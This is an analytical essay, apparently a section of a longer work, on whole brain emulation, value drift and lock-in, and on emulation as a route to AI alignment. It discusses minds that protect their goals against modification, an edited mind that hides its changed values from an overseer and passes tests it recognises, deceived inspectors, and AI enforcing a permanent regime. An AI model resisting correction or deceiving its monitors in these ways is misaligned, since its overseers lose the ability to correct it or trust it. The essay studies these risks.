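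History suggests that few owners are so careful. Investment returns have long been well above economic growth, so a patient family or institution could have acquired a growing share of future wealth at little cost. Yet *Long Legacies* finds little sign of this and cites the old pattern of families gaining and losing a fortune within three generations. Hanson suggests that parents discount the future because a child carries only half of their genes, and that institutions have learned not to leave large sums where their managers could steal them. A reader thought ageing explained most of the pattern, since people have little reason to save for a self who will be old or dead. An emulated owner would not age or need heirs, so she might do better, but she would still have to trust somebody with her money.

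Bostrom doubts that the market alone would protect such owners. More productive minds might rob them, openly or by persuading governments to pass unfair laws. The owners could try to rob them back, but would probably lose more than they gained. Over the years, some owners would also give up their hobbies for work, and unless as many workers did the reverse, the leisured population would shrink even without theft. Finally, many people might want such lives to exist in the distant future, but each might leave it to the others to pay for them.

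He doesn't think open conflict would necessarily destroy the inefficient, though. Alliances would probably include both efficient and inefficient minds, and advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently to an ally in a way that others could verify. Some of the inefficient could then bargain their way into an alliance that went on to win, and be permanently safe.

Many inefficient practices survive today. Assadi notes, for example, that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. He argues that such practices survive because of two conditions that may be temporary. First, people now live far above subsistence. But if a given stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push it back towards subsistence. Second, technology now changes so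 quickly that no set of practices has time to crowd out the rest before conditions change again. Emulated minds might keep technology changing that fast, but copying them would almost immediately reduce anyone who lived on wages to subsistence.

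## Ways to keep values stable, and their costs

Emulated minds would have ways to resist these pressures that human families have never had. A human mother who wants her convictions to outlive her can only teach them to her children, who may not keep them. If each generation kept 90 per cent of the previous one's values, about 35 per cent would remain after ten generations. An emulated mother could start a copy that shared all her convictions, or she could go on living herself. She could also save her current state, run it in 200 years and ask what it thought of her descendants.

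These are reasons to think that emulation would preserve values better than birth and upbringing do. They depend on emulated minds wanting to keep their values, and on the tools still working while those minds learn, edit themselves and compete for a living.

### Why a mind would protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost any advanced system with goals will try to protect them from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on the paper, gives an example. Suppose a system that can rewrite itself loves books, and an arsonist suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them. The system has to judge the suggestion by its current goals, and a future spent burning books is terrible by that standard. But a faster algorithm would help it with books for the rest of its existence. It therefore has reason to improve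 itself, but only after checking carefully that the improvement leaves its goals unchanged. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this aim of preserving current goals "goal-content integrity".

How careful the system should be depends on what it stands to gain. Say it will save 5,000 books if it stays as it is. An upgrade would let it save 10,000, but with probability *p* the upgrade will corrupt its goals and it will burn 10,000 instead. The expected result of upgrading is

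10,000 × (1 − *p*) − 10,000 × *p* = 10,000 × (1 − 2*p*)

This is better than 5,000 as long as *p* is below 25 per cent. If refusing the upgrade would bankrupt the system, so that it saved no books, the upgrade would be worth accepting at any risk below 50 per cent, even if the system cared a great deal about its goal. Shulman expects emulated minds to face a similar choice, because competition could force them to adopt edits that raise productivity at some risk of insanity or changed values.

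An emulation may also have reason to trade away some of its values. Bostrom points out that an agent whose goals others can inspect might adopt a new one to win their trust, such as valuing keeping its promises for its own sake. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) includes a harsher case, in which criminal systems agree to add respect for the law to their goals to stay out of prison. An emulated worker who could not pay for hardware might likewise let an employer edit out one value in order to keep the others.

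Some philosophers doubt that dropping a goal is a mistake. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) imagine Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. They think she hasn't been irrational about means, because she never fails at a goal she has at the time. A critic on LessWrong replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the desire overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argued that if she doesn't press it, she goes wrong on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall then and knowingly prevents one.

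A commenter in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* expressed the disagreement as two different sums that a mind might try to maximise:

Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ)  or  Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, *V*₀ scores that state by the mind's present values, and *V*ₜ scores it by the mind's values at time *t*. A mind that maximises the first sum will protect its values, while one that maximises the second would, as the commenter noted, like to give itself very easy goals.

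People seem to value some things only while they care about them, and other things regardless. Someone who enjoys cake may not mind losing the taste for it, while someone devoted to a forest wants the trees to stand even if they themselves stop caring. An emulated mind would therefore have good reason to protect its commitments, but much less to protect its appetites. In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors also allowed that a being with well-being has a separate reason to keep a goal if losing it would make its life worse.

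### Goals that nobody has written down

Omohundro expects a self-improving system to state its goals as an explicit utility function, which scores every outcome, and then to protect that function. He also expects it to remove contradictions in its preferences, because someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for every trip.

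Conflicts among a person's values are seldom so pointless. A nurse may believe that her own children come first and also that everyone's suffering matters equally. To write her values as a utility function, she would have to decide how much each belief counts against the other, which she has never done. If she then protected the function from change, she would be preserving a weighting she did not hold before.

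Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are and want to keep finding out. People also sometimes change their values on purpose. For example, a man who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love that child for its own sake.

An emulated person might want to protect their values without being able to list them. A saved state helps because it contains those values even if no one has put them into words.

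### Verified copies

Bostrom suggests checking that each copy is identical to its original before anyone runs it. Storing an emulated mind's synapses would take about 2.7 million gigabytes, or 2.2 × 10¹⁶ bits. If the equipment misread one bit in 10¹⁵, each copy would contain about 22 errors. But a computer can reduce each section of the file to a short number, called a checksum, which would almost certainly change if any bit had changed. Recopying the sections whose checksums don't match the original's would practically stop mutation in the ordinary sense.

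Even a perfect check at the start would not prevent later changes. Bostrom expects new kinds of mind to arise anyway as minds grow up, learn, encounter new ideas, and install new abilities whose combined effects nobody predicted. A verified copy would also reproduce any fault in the original's learning rules.

Accurate copying also helps any workaholics in the original population, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. To prevent unwanted variants from arising, a society might have to ban personal experiments, enhancement and any reorganisation of its own institutions. He calls this a "fossilized world" and rejects it. He would use prevention only where it takes few resources, is ethical, and targets a harm that is specific and easy to foresee.

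### One edit under a safety pact

Bostrom's idea of a safety pact allows experiments but makes them reversible. Before editing yourself, you give someone you trust the power to undo the edit if it changes you in a way you would not have approved of beforehand. An emulated mind could give this power to a copy of itself.

He offers only an outline. As an example of how it might work, take Ana, an emulated translator who wants a larger working memory but fears that the edit will weaken her attachment to her brother, whom she supports:

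1. Ana saves her state and starts two copies from it. One will be her overseer. The other, the control, will live through the same months as Ana but without the edit.
2. Ana gives the overseer control of the computer she runs on for six months.
3. An editor enlarges Ana's working memory.
4. Once a month the overseer compares Ana with the control. Between checks she pauses herself, so that she changes as little as possible.
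5. After six months she either accepts the edit or restores Ana's saved state.

Suppose that by the end Ana is sending her brother half as much money as the control is. When the overseer asks why, Ana says he has been gambling it away and produces his bank records. The overseer shows the records to the control, who also cuts her payments. The evidence would have changed Ana's mind even without the edit, so the edit stays. If instead the control keeps paying and Ana can say only that her brother no longer matters much to her, the overseer restores the saved state.

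The second step has to come before the third. Once Ana's values have changed, Omohundro's argument applies to the new ones, and she has a reason to protect them from the overseer. Restoring the saved state would also erase six months of her memories, and she might regard that as dying.

Even a good overseer would let some damage through. Suppose that one edit in five harms Ana's values, and that the overseer catches 90 per cent of the harmful edits but also reverses 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100 edits she keeps 72 harmless and two harmful ones, so about 2.7 per cent of those she keeps are harmful. After 50 accepted edits, the chance that at least one was harmful is

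1 − 0.973⁵⁰ ≈ 75 per cent

A pact like this might work well for a few changes and badly for a long series.

It is hardest to apply when the edits succeed. Suppose that after ten edits Ana is far better than her overseer at both economics and moral philosophy. She stops giving to a charity they both supported, and explains why with an argument the overseer can't follow. She may have found a real mistake, or she may have stopped caring and come up with a convincing excuse.

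The overseer could reverse anything she doesn't understand, but this would limit Ana to conclusions that the old Ana could have checked, and would lose much of the benefit of the edits. She could take Ana's word for it, but then the pact would give no protection. Or she could pass the decision to a version of Ana from after the ninth edit, who understands more. But if each version is checked only by the one before it, Ana could end up changing as much as the person in Sotala's example who drifted into permanent bliss.

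Several measures could partly help. The overseer could be given more time, perhaps a year for an argument that took Ana a week. Several intermediate versions could explain the argument separately, and the overseer could look for disagreements. She could also study Ana's behaviour, such as whether Ana still helps strangers when it means giving something up. If Ana had merely become careless, she would probably fail some of these tests, but if she were hiding a change, she might recognise them and pass. The safest pact would limit how far Ana could get ahead of her overseer, and so how much she could improve.

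### Resets to a saved state

Shulman would prevent drift by not letting copies live long enough to change. Members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after a short period of work, and fresh copies of the same saved state would replace them. Before choosing a state to copy, the group could put it through staged situations and watch how its software responds. This would test loyalty better than any method human employers have, because a fresh copy cannot tell a test from real life if it receives the same information in both.

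Resets would even limit the effects of errors in an emulation's learning rules. If the emulation that forgot too quickly were reset every month, the man's devotion to his brother would never drop by more than 0.2 points, instead of dropping by 12 points in ten years.

A mind that resets every 30 days would also never learn anything that takes longer than that. Hanson's objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that uniform copies lose innovation and specialist skill, therefore applies to resets too. The copies would fall out of date as well. If it takes one day to explain each year of missed events, a mind whose saved state is ten years old would spend a third of each cycle catching up, and one whose saved state is 30 years old would have no time left to work.

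The group could occasionally save a new state after some learning, but that state would include any other changes too. Hanson thinks that Shulman pictures values as a small file that can stay the same while the rest of the mind adapts, and he doubts that values separate so neatly in large minds. A surgeon who gets used to blood may also get used to other people's pain. Hanson expects that finding and removing such differences across many specialists could be very expensive.

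Resets therefore suit some jobs better than others. Shulman has soldiers, officials and police in mind, for whom steady loyalty may be worth more than new ideas, but for a researcher the loss of new ideas would be enormous. There is also a moral loss, because an official whose state reverts every month can never outgrow a prejudice. Only minds that don't object to deletion would agree to be reset, so a society that relied on resets would already have changed the mix of values it was trying to protect.

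### Small edits and long pauses

An emulated mind could also improve itself slowly, using each gain in understanding to make the next edit safer. Suppose that the first edit costs it 5 per cent of its values, and that the loss from each later edit is a fixed fraction *k* of the loss before. If the losses simply add up, the total can never exceed

5 / (1 − *k*) per cent

With *k* = 0.8, the mind loses at most 25 per cent of its values, however many edits it makes. If longer pauses gave it more time to study itself and brought *k* down to 0.5, the limit would be 10 per cent. If it learned nothing about protecting its values, *k* would be 1 and there would be no limit.

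Nobody knows what *k* would be, but it might well be above 1 for a while, since edits that make a mind cleverer also make it more complicated. Whatever *k* is, the first few edits are the most dangerous, because the mind making them understands itself no better than we do.

Pauses between edits would also expose slow faults, such as the disorder that takes five years to develop, if each pause lasted that long. Ten edits would then take 50 years of experience, or ten calendar years at five times human speed. A rival that made an edit every month of experience would make 600 in the same period. Most of those edits might be bad, but a rival that kept only the profitable ones could take the cautious mind's job long before the rival's own faults appeared. A mind could therefore wait five years between edits only if it had savings or if every mind had to wait.

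### Taxes and subsidies

Laws could make caution and humanlike minds more affordable. Bostrom considers banning outsourcing to rented modules, but thinks a ban would be very wasteful because some work is best done that way. He prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that stay more or less human. Modules would then do the jobs where they were most useful, and the government could set the tax and subsidy rates so that humanlike minds survived.

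The accountants who gave up enjoying food show how this might work. They earned $100 a day, those who refused earned about $83, and hardware cost $90. If half the accountants have streamlined and prices stay the same, taxing each streamlined accountant $8.30 a day pays for an $8.30 subsidy to each of the others. Everyone then has about $91.50, enough to cover the hardware. If nine in ten have streamlined, a tax of only $1.67 pays for a subsidy of $15. The policy gets cheaper for each taxpayer as humanlike minds become rarer, but those minds would also have fewer votes to defend it.

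Equal incomes alone would not keep the two groups in proportion, because an accountant who still enjoys eating will spend some of the surplus on food, while a streamlined colleague spends it on copies of itself. The government would also have to make copying more expensive for the streamlined group and limit how many minds could claim the subsidy. Bostrom notes that a guaranteed minimum income would quickly go bankrupt if emulated minds could copy themselves freely, and a subsidy for being human has the same weakness.

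Officials would also need a test of who counted as humanlike. Lineages that did just enough to pass would have an advantage over those that lived as they pleased. After many rounds of copying, the subsidy might support minds that were good at appearing humanlike during inspections, for example by telling jokes.

Bostrom would restrict other kinds of mind only if they threatened to take over the niches in which humanlike minds could live. He does not want to tax other minds out of existence, because most would be harmless and many useful, as other species are to us. Machines that felt nothing might leave humanlike minds with a smaller share of the world's wealth but more wealth in total.

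### A singleton to enforce the rules

A country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals. Suppose the policy cuts its growth rate by a fifth. If its rivals' economies grow by 10 per cent a year and its own grows by 8, its size relative to theirs halves in about 38 years. If their economies double every 30 days, its relative size halves in 150 days and falls to less than a thousandth of its starting value in a little over four years. Selection would then act on countries instead of minds. Bostrom adds that governments might foresee this and give up their protections before anyone had overtaken them.

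He concludes that if competition is heading towards a world without humanlike minds, only a singleton could prevent it, because a singleton has no rivals to outcompete it if it grew slowly. The singleton could be a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading powers rather than a dictatorship, or perhaps even a moral code that nearly everyone shared and enforced. It could also allow a good deal of experimentation, since it could still intervene later.

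It would be difficult to build because countries that don't trust one another would have to build it. Shulman proposes that they inspect each other with mixed teams of emulated minds, with each country contributing copies of a lineage it trusts. Each team would run inside a program whose code anyone could read, and the members would examine every incoming signal together. Any member could raise the alarm without the others' consent. Messages to the outside would be short and public, so that nobody could hide military secrets in them. The inspectors would regularly revert to their saved states and forget what they had seen, so a country could admit them without revealing its defences to an enemy.

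This is an ingenious answer to the problem of trust, but copies share their weaknesses. A trick that fooled one inspector would probably fool all the copies in that country's contingent at once, whereas human inspectors make different mistakes.

Shulman and Bostrom both admit a larger danger. A government with unlimited loyal copies could assign one to watch each resident, and could use them to defend a liberal constitution or to run a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

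### Values fixed for ever

Methods that preserve good values also preserve bad ones. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted forever without foreign interference.

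MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Values lock in at a certain time if many different values might have prevailed among the powerful before then, but only a much smaller set could afterwards. Society may keep changing in other ways.

In their main example, a dominant power gives a designed AI the goal of enforcing a constitution indefinitely, puts it in charge of soldiers and police, and stores copies of it in several places. As the AI learns, officials occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret what they wrote.

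Rulers who could design new minds could make citizens who sincerely shared their values, and would then not need to impose those values by force or spy on anyone. Individuals could also alter their own minds. A religious zealot might remove their own ability to doubt, or adopt the wish to obey a particular teacher and to keep that wish. MacAskill expects that social pressure could lead ordinary people to make themselves incapable of holding views their neighbours found abhorrent.

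Even without tyranny, keeping values stable might preserve moral errors. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. MacAskill thinks the same may be true of morality. If so, people who live forever and copy their convictions perfectly would remove one of the main ways moral errors end.

He also argues that a ruler could reach permanent power in stages, by using 10 secure years to arrange the next 20, those 20 to arrange the next 40, and so on. Ten such terms would last 10,230 years. If the risk of losing power were 10 per cent in every term, the ruler would have a 35 per cent chance of keeping power through all ten, and would almost certainly lose it eventually. But if the risk started at 10 per cent and halved each term, the chance of never losing power would be about 81 per cent. No government has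 yet kept its risk of losing power falling for long.

Holden Karnofsky had made a similar argument, based largely on digital people. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he later listed lock-in as a weak point of his case and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". History gives some reason to doubt lock-in, since empires and creeds that looked permanent have usually broken up. MacAskill replies that history could still settle, as a roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. Rulers have lost power because they died, made mistakes, or faced rebels, new technologies or foreign armies, and he thinks advanced technology and power over the whole world could remove most of these causes.

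Of all the dangers, copying seems least likely to remove the one posed by colleagues. Self-Aware Systems notes that a system with many copies will still want to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to its goals than of theirs. A dozen copies of Stalin in a Politburo would all be suspicious, and each would want to rule and know exactly what the others were capable of. Copies devoted to a doctrine would get on much better than copies devoted to their own power, so a doctrine may be easier to make permanent than a tyrant's rule.

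One compromise is to protect the way people change their minds and leave their conclusions open. MacAskill counts a procedure for reflecting on values among the things that could persist. Ana's overseer used a simple one when she accepted a change that came from evidence and would have reversed one that did not. But whoever writes the procedure can exclude people from it. Slaveholders in 1800, for example, could have agreed to revise their morals only after fair debate among men of property, and could have kept to that rule for centuries without hearing from slaves.

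## Emulated minds and designed AI as carriers of human values

In MacAskill's example, emulated copies of Stalin keep his regime going, while *AGI and Lock-in* describes a designed AI that enforces a constitution. Either kind of mind could carry values far into the future. Some researchers would rather trust emulations, which start out as people, and see them as a way to make superhuman intelligence safe.

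*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares the safety of three routes to human-level AI: building it from the ground up, basing it loosely on the principles of the brain, and emulating a whole brain. Only an emulation copies a particular person, so AI loosely based on the brain counts as designed AI.

### How emulation became a safety proposal

Researchers call an AI aligned if it reliably pursues what people want. Nobody knows how to guarantee this for an AI much cleverer than its makers. Emulation looks like a shortcut because a copy of a decent person would already have decent values. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of a paper by Chalmers, makes the modest claim that superhuman AI that grew out of an emulation would at least begin with something like our values. Most of this discussion assumes, with Hume, that a mind can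 become more intelligent without changing what it cares about. If Kant was right that reason shapes a mind's values, starting with good values would do less to ensure that the mind has good values later.

For years emulation did not seem urgent, since most people expected it to take a long time and had no firm view about AI. Then many of them began to expect human-level AI soon. In May 2023 thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to ask whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation enough to help. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the strategy makes sense only if human-level AI is not extremely close, if money and effort can greatly accelerate emulation, and if doing so does not create other dangers. The participants voted for the most promising projects, and the top three received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. Foresight Institute's *Advancing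 Safe AI* still presents emulation as a possible route to alignment.

### The case for starting with a person

Koene thinks the alternative is incoherent because an AI that keeps learning cannot also keep a fixed "friendly" goal. People want AI because it can learn and adapt, but some thinking beings learn to modify their own reward mechanisms in response to new information. He believes humans have already begun to do so. He also doubts that countries would cooperate well enough to ensure that everyone built only friendly machines.

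This argument is too quick to infer changing goals from learning. A chess program can improve for years and still have winning as its only goal, because its programmers keep the rule for scoring a game separate from the part that learns. Omohundro's book-loving system would also defend its goal. Koene's worry applies more strongly to an AI trained as one large network, because nobody can identify the numbers that encode its goals and protect them while the rest changes.

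But an emulated mind also learns, and its values aren't protected from change either. Koene doesn't claim they are. He would rely on a balance of power, because people already live among intelligent beings whose goals nobody has fixed, and none is clever enough to dominate all the rest. He hopes emulation would let humans keep up with AI and so extend the balance. That works only if no emulated mind gets far ahead of the others.

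Another argument starts from the premise that an emulated mind's values would suffer some damage on the way to superhuman intelligence. A designed AI may either have the right goals, and the future goes extremely well, or have the wrong ones, and everyone dies. An edited human would more likely end up in between, with values that are partly corrupted but still recognisable. However, people are capable of cruelty, so this route could also lead to something worse than extinction.

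Suppose that the best future is worth 100 points, extinction 0 and a permanent tyranny −100. If designed AI has a 40 per cent chance of the best future and otherwise causes extinction, it is worth 40 points on average. If an edited human produces a future worth 60 points, except that with probability *q* it produces the tyranny, the average is

60 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q* = 60 − 160*q*

Emulation is then the better choice as long as *q* is below 12.5 per cent. The numbers are invented, and the 60 is the most doubtful. A mind that kept 60 per cent of its values might create a future worth almost nothing if it lost its concern for other people's suffering.

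The first volunteers might also be the wrong people to copy. Early scans would destroy the brain with no assurance that the copy would work, so they would attract people who take risks lightly. Choosing among the preserved brains of people who had already died would partly avoid this problem.

Emulated researchers might also have more time to make AI safe. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leader is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader gets emulation first and can run its researchers at a thousand times human speed, those four years become 4,000 years of work on safety. At five times human speed, they become 20 years. That would still help a great deal, although one per cent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about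 20 such researchers.

Salamon adds that emulated supervisors would speed up along with their computers, so faster chips would no longer give AI experiments an advantage over them. At present, better hardware speeds up the experiments but not their human supervisors' thinking.

### A stage on the way to designed AI

Salamon does not think the world could stop at emulation. If human researchers can design superhuman AI, emulated researchers can design it sooner, unless something permanently halts the research. Competition could also erode the emulations' values before they finished, or one lineage could seize power. She expects the eventual outcome to be totalitarian rule, extinction, or a rapid growth in machine intelligence, whether or not people control it. Developing emulation before superhuman AI would be worthwhile if it made a good outcome more likely, and she thinks it probably would.

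She is least sure that anyone could make emulation come first. It needs better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and the neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck. Progress in all three would also help people build AI loosely based on the brain, which is less predictable than emulation. A government that doubled its neuroscience funding to get emulation sooner might therefore get this kind of AI sooner instead.

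### Human values are not the same as kindness

In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley argues that the safety proposal has the order backwards, because people need aligned AI before they can safely emulate anyone. Having human desires is very different from wanting other humans to get what they desire. The second attitude is love, which people don't reliably feel towards strangers.

MacAskill's uploaded Stalin would pass any test of continuity with human values, whether it required the same content or an unbroken chain, but that would not protect anyone living under his rule. How good such continuity is depends on the humans involved, and power may make them worse.

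Dearnaley mainly fears a race to self-improvement, in which a kind person with an IQ of 1,000 would be helpless against a ruthless one with an IQ of 10,000. He doesn't think simulated palaces and servants would satisfy a would-be dictator, who would also want real power over other people. He would put a well-aligned AI, at least twice as clever as the cleverest emulated person, in charge of enforcing the law. Anyone who wanted to enhance themselves might have to accept close supervision or give up some mental privacy.

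He would also give all the copies of a person one shared vote. The ten workaholics who multiplied until they made up 91 per cent of the population would then still have only ten votes in 1,000. They would do most of the work and own much of the wealth, but they would not have the votes to abolish everyone else's holidays.

His comparison is a little unfair because it sets real people against a morally perfect AI, which nobody has built. A real designed AI might be worse than an ordinary person. Those choosing whom to copy could at least examine decades of each candidate's conduct. But that conduct took place among equals and under the constraint of courts and police, so it is weaker evidence of how the person would behave with unlimited copies and no rivals. One reader replied that researchers could edit, monitor and control an emulated person in a laboratory, and conceded that this was dystopian.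 It would also make the person's natural values less important than the researchers' own.

### What partly finished brains could do

Developing brain emulation might be dangerous even if a finished emulation would be safe. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World*, a guest essay in Scientific American, asks whether to slow the research that emulation depends on, since emulated minds might take all the income that biological people live on. Its author thinks the medical and other benefits probably outweigh the risks for now.

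The 2026 article *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a more immediate danger. Long before scientists completed a human emulation, they would have accurate models of single neurons, pieces of cortex and whole animal brains. Someone at an AI company could take the cortex of an emulated mouse, multiply its neurons many times over, and train the result to do useful work. The company would get the brain's methods of learning without the rest of a human being, including whatever makes people care about one another. Filling gaps in an emulation with machine learning would bring the same danger closer.

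A reader objected that AI companies are improving their systems quickly anyway, so a few ideas from mouse brains would hardly matter, and that companies could not use those ideas if governments banned AI research. The author replied that a ban would be hard to maintain while emulation projects kept discovering new ways for machines to learn. The author added that the reader's plan relies on emulated humans being able to do something AI cannot. If they can, someone must have put that ability into a computer before the emulation was complete, and others could copy it.

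This is a good answer to people who want emulated minds for their intelligence. It is a weaker answer to those who want them for their values, because a person could be worth consulting even if AI were better at every task.

The author allows some exceptions. A completely secret project could in principle produce a human emulation without leaking anything, but the author doubts that one could stay secret for so long. If another group had already worked out how the brain learns, an emulation project would reveal little that was new. A model that copied only the brain's electrical signalling, without its learning, might also leak less. But while such a model might behave like a person for half a minute, it could not form a new belief, and language models can already hold a short conversation.

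Wiring maps are the most promising exception. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Steven Byrnes (2023) agrees that an attempt at emulation would probably produce brain-like AI first, but he thinks a rapid advance in mapping could at least begin to change that order. In the discussion of the 2026 article, a supporter of such maps said that the cortex learns in much the same way throughout, so small samples already show most of what a whole map would about how it learns. Innate drives, including those behind loneliness and compassion, instead come from a few thousand small groups of neurons that all work differently, according to the same supporter. Biologists carefully study about ten of these groups a year, so finishing would take centuries, but a map could show them which groups to study first.

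This suggests that engineers might carry human values forward by learning how compassion works in people and building something similar into a designed AI, without copying anyone. The article's author remains sceptical, partly because publishing a map would make partial emulations easier to build and partly because funders have often failed to tell safe research from dangerous research. The two also disagree about strategy. Someone who wants to delay human-level AI for as long as possible would see even a small leak as a loss, while someone who expects it to arrive regardless may accept a small leak in exchange for a better understanding of human motives.

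### Which is likely to come first

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulation would come too late to help. It predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Such an AI could do nearly all the thinking that emulation requires, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak in.

| Step after human-level AI arrives | Time | What limits the speed |
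|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons change with experience | 3–12 months | Each batch of laboratory neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Emulate a mouse and check its behaviour | 2–4 months | Each corrected attempt takes weeks or months |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

Done in sequence, these steps take 7 to 20 months. The author thinks about six months might be possible if everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion, but that over a year is more realistic. Scanning one human brain in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that nobody yet makes in such numbers. The scan also destroys the brain, so a team that later found it had missed an important molecule could not scan the same brain again.

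Other forecasts put emulation later still if scientists have to work without such help. Asimov Press's essay gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but allows that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI* reports that Anders Sandberg's median date is 2064. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human within five years, which would mean by 2028, though nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

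Designed AI has kept advancing quickly. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Nothing in the past year makes the memo's order of arrival look less likely. Current AI may not make emulation arrive much sooner. Max Schons, who wrote the Asimov Press essay, doubts that AI can speed up every one of the dozens of physical steps involved.

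Schons began studying emulation hoping it would make AI safer, but he is now less certain. He expects the first human models to combine data from many brains and so not resemble any particular person. This is a serious problem for the safety proposal because such a model would have no lifetime of good conduct to be judged by.

The memo's author sees one situation in which emulation might still matter, a worldwide moratorium on more advanced AI that lasted long enough for someone to finish an emulation. Suppose that the moratorium has a small probability *h* of collapsing each month, and that emulation takes *T* months. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the moratorium would have collapsed in exactly that interval, which has a probability of about

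*h* × Δ × *e*⁻ʰᵀ

This probability is largest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(*eT*). The author guesses that spending $100 million now would save 0.3 months out of 12, which makes the probability at most 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 per cent, but uses 0.3 per cent as a fairer figure. The author also sees only a 10 per cent chance that emulated people would be useful for safety at all, and a 10 per cent chance that countries would then agree on a moratorium. If success in that case cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the $100 million would reduce the overall risk by about three in a million.

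Each of these inputs is a guess, and someone who thought a moratorium five times as likely would get an answer five times as large. The estimate may also be too high, because the 12-month figure depends on very capable AI doing most of the scientific work. If the moratorium began before such AI existed, it would have to last for decades. If it began afterwards, people would be relying on that AI to build the emulation, and if they could not trust it, they could not be sure that it had copied the person's values correctly.

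### Living in a world that designed AI has already changed

Hanson's 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First" forecast that emulated lawyers would copy themselves until wages fell to the cost of hardware. The forecast assumed that uploads would arrive before designed AI. If designed AI comes first, emulated lawyers may be too expensive to compete. A current AI system can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. An emulated person would need several hours at about $40,000 an hour, roughly a million times as much. A simplified brain model might cut that cost a thousandfold, but the AI would still be a thousand times cheaper. Jacob Cannell argued at the 2023 workshop that emulation is worth pursuing as a source of labour only if it costs no more than human-level AI.

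Selection for people who will work for almost nothing, or for accountants who gave up enjoying food, would then become much weaker, because even they could not earn enough to pay for their computers. Emulated minds would mostly live on savings or on somebody else's support, and whoever provided the support would decide which of them to copy. If a government or a designed AI paid, minds that pleased it would multiply. Selection could still change their values, but towards whatever the sponsor liked instead of whatever the labour market rewarded.

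Editing would also become more powerful. An AI that could produce a human emulation within a year or two would understand brains far better than any neuroscientist does now, so it would not have to work by trial and error through thousands of damaged copies. It might be able to enlarge a translator's memory without affecting her love for her brother, but it could also remove that love just as precisely.

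The values of the future as a whole would then depend mainly on designed AI and on the people, if any, who controlled it. Emulated minds could preserve their own values well and still have little influence over such a world, like a small religious community in a large modern state. A powerful AI that cared about people might even make them safer than in Hanson's world by protecting them from competition, as Bostrom wanted a singleton to do, but an AI that did not care could turn them off.

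Emulations might still be useful as witnesses to human values. The memo's author doubts that AI developers need them for this, because language models already contain detailed information about human values and living people can answer questions for much less money. That is a fair point about the next few decades, but an AI can describe human values accurately without caring about them, much as some patients with brain damage know moral rules that no longer move them. In 300 years, there may also be nobody left to ask who thinks as people do today.

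Storing an emulated mind's saved state would be cheap compared with running it. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing 2.7 million gigabytes costs about $54,000 a month, roughly as much as running the mind for 80 minutes. Even a society transformed by designed AI could easily afford to keep saved emulations of a few people from the twenty-first century to consult, but whoever woke them would decide whether their answers changed anything.
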